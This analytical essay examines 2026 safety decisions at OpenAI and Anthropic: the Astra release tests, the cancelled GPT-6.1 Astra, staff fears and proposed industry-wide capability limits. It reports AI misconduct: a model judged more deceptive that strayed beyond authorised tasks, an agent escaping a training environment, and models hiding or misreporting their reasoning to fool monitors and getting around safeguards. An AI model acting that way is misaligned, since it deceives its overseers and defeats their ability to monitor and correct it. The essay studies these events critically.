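OpenAI published test results to justify the release. When testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set up decoy targets modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve in the first test, leaving other filters to catch them. The framework sets no pass mark for such a test, so outsiders can't tell whether a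 refusal rate of 80% would have delayed the release.

OpenAI did not mention China or any rival developer in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, and it did not use its competitor clause. Anyone who thought every delay helps China would have had an obvious reason to complain about this delay.

OpenAI was slowing down largely alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. If the two companies were roughly level, America's lead over China did not depend on OpenAI that month, because Anthropic was carrying on. OpenAI could therefore have believed the race argument completely and still accepted the delay, which risked its position against Anthropic.

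OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the framework. The timing is suspicious because the framework was just starting to constrain the company, but OpenAI judged Astra under the existing version, and the changes it described would add requirements during training.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Reuters, summarising the Journal's story, reported that the model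 was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

The rule that required this is harder to identify. The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, but GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed because of its behaviour. OpenAI had announced in August that it now wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour (acting as intended and accepting human oversight) throughout training. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also described an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. GPT-6.1 Astra probably failed a newer and stricter requirement than any of the published thresholds.

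OpenAI gave up a planned product when no clear public promise required it to, which makes the decision more impressive in one way. But the decision is also harder to check because the bar was unpublished, and OpenAI could lower it next time without anyone noticing.

Jain cited the company's own standards as the reason, not a competitor's behaviour. OpenAI did mention competitors when it described another pause that September. After an AI agent escaped from a training environment, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models, and it later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. OpenAI was now saying that being careful had hurt its competitive position, whereas in March 2025 it had used competition as a reason not to be restrained.

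By November, OpenAI was describing these changes as its normal practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers safeguards from early research to release, and the company acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. But the cancelled release did not delay the company for long, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out that month.

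### Business reasons for a delay

A company that delays a model for safety may also have ordinary reasons. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest is that the model may have been a bad product. OpenAI had designed it to carry out complex tasks with less human help, and few customers want to give such tasks to a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI might have cancelled the launch even if nobody there had worried about catastrophe.

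OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. A company in that position loses less by pausing a training run, since it can use some of the chips to serve customers. The shortage can't explain the August slowdown, which came before Astra's release, but it may have reduced what OpenAI lost by pausing in September.

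The risk of losing employees may also have contributed to OpenAI's pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and also that more researchers would have left without a pause.

Investors could have pushed OpenAI toward either speed or caution. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies preparing to go public, which meant showing Wall Street fast growth while assuring governments that their models were safe. A delay hurts growth, but another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have hurt the share sale more.

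GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October, but only people inside OpenAI know how much each of these considerations mattered, and they may disagree.

### The staff who think the best models are unsafe

The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the systems monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

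Neither company's framework makes staff opinion a reason to stop, and some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Neither company denied the report in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. If that meant protection against theft, the delay may have helped protect America's lead.

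Neither reply, as Mills quotes them, gives China as a reason to keep going. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, though he didn't name a country. He also said the most senior employees were the most worried.

The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would sacrifice a lot of revenue but not the technical lead, so it hardly conflicts with the race argument. Internal use can be very valuable. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Chinese developers also could not train their own models on the outputs of a model they couldn't access. A company that cared only about beating China might therefore prefer to keep its best model private.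 Stopping training, by contrast, would risk the lead, and neither company had agreed to do that indefinitely.

Developers may also keep a model unreleased for reasons other than caution. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using "Model 2", which it had no plans to release, for coding and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell.

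### The proposals for shared limits

In August and September, OpenAI slowed down while its competitors were free to continue. Siddiqui reported that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers. Two months later, OpenAI made a more specific proposal.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki. Developers would agree on limits to how capable their models could become, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor what the models do well enough. Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity.

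Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model assigns a probability *p* to each piece of the text, given what comes before it. The *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that developers agree not to go below.

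On 30 November, Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on OpenAI's behalf in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

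In discussing competition between countries as well as companies, Altman and Brockman acknowledged that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security. They also wanted "every frontier lab", which on its face includes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, to put human control ahead of building superintelligence. They did not say how to get a Chinese company to agree.

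OpenAI's other statements give governments a larger role. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, with common measurements and procedures for reporting incidents, and said that the United States should lead. In a separate policy statement, the company promised to advocate international rules on when AI development should slow or stop, but it would start with a voluntary industry effort "with or without government support". It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI wants governments to enforce the limits or only to endorse them.

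### Kaplan's answer and the problem of checking

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. He agreed on the aim, which he described as avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems with nobody in control.

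Kaplan objected to loss as the measure. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns by predicting huge amounts of text, so it leaves out what the model later gains from reinforcement learning. Loss is also easy to game, and limiting it would push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead. That could make things worse, because Mills's sources blamed this kind of training for models that learn to cheat and get around their safeguards.

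Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed nearly all of that progress. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful to track and wants every frontier developer to publish its scores.

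Comparing companies is also difficult. Models split text into pieces differently, and developers test them on different data, so two equally good models can get different scores. An agreement would need a standard test run by someone outside the companies.

If a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a pretrained model, anyone with enough computing power can measure its loss. But by then the model is finished, and the limits are supposed to stop a developer before it builds something too capable. Checking whether a developer is staying within the limits would require access to its private training runs. American developers have not yet agreed to give one another such access, let alone negotiated it with Chinese developers.

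### What the proposals imply about the race argument

If developers' lobbying is read as claiming that any restraint helps China, a shared limit is the hardest kind of voluntary restraint to reconcile with it. A limit that every American developer accepts would reduce the country's lead as much as a law would, unless Chinese developers slowed down too. A company that thought every restraint helped China should refuse to join, or at least insist that China join first.

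The proposals fit the law-only reading better, since OpenAI was willing to start without the government. But they also remove the best defence of that reading, that a company's own framework leaves other American developers free to stay ahead of China. If OpenAI signed such an agreement, it could no longer cite China as a reason to oppose a law with the same content, though it could still object on other grounds.

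OpenAI's worry about careful developers being left behind applies to any competitor, but in August the one that kept going was Anthropic.

The companies may still be acting tactically. An agreement with no numerical limit, inspections or penalties is easy to propose, and it might persuade lawmakers that the industry can regulate itself. Each company also has an interest in choosing a measure on which its rivals would reach the limit first. Publishing the loss curves is better evidence of sincerity because the companies gave up some secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where OpenAI stood, and Kaplan released Anthropic's curves within two weeks. Accepting a specific limit would be a much greater sacrifice, particularly for the company that would reach it first.
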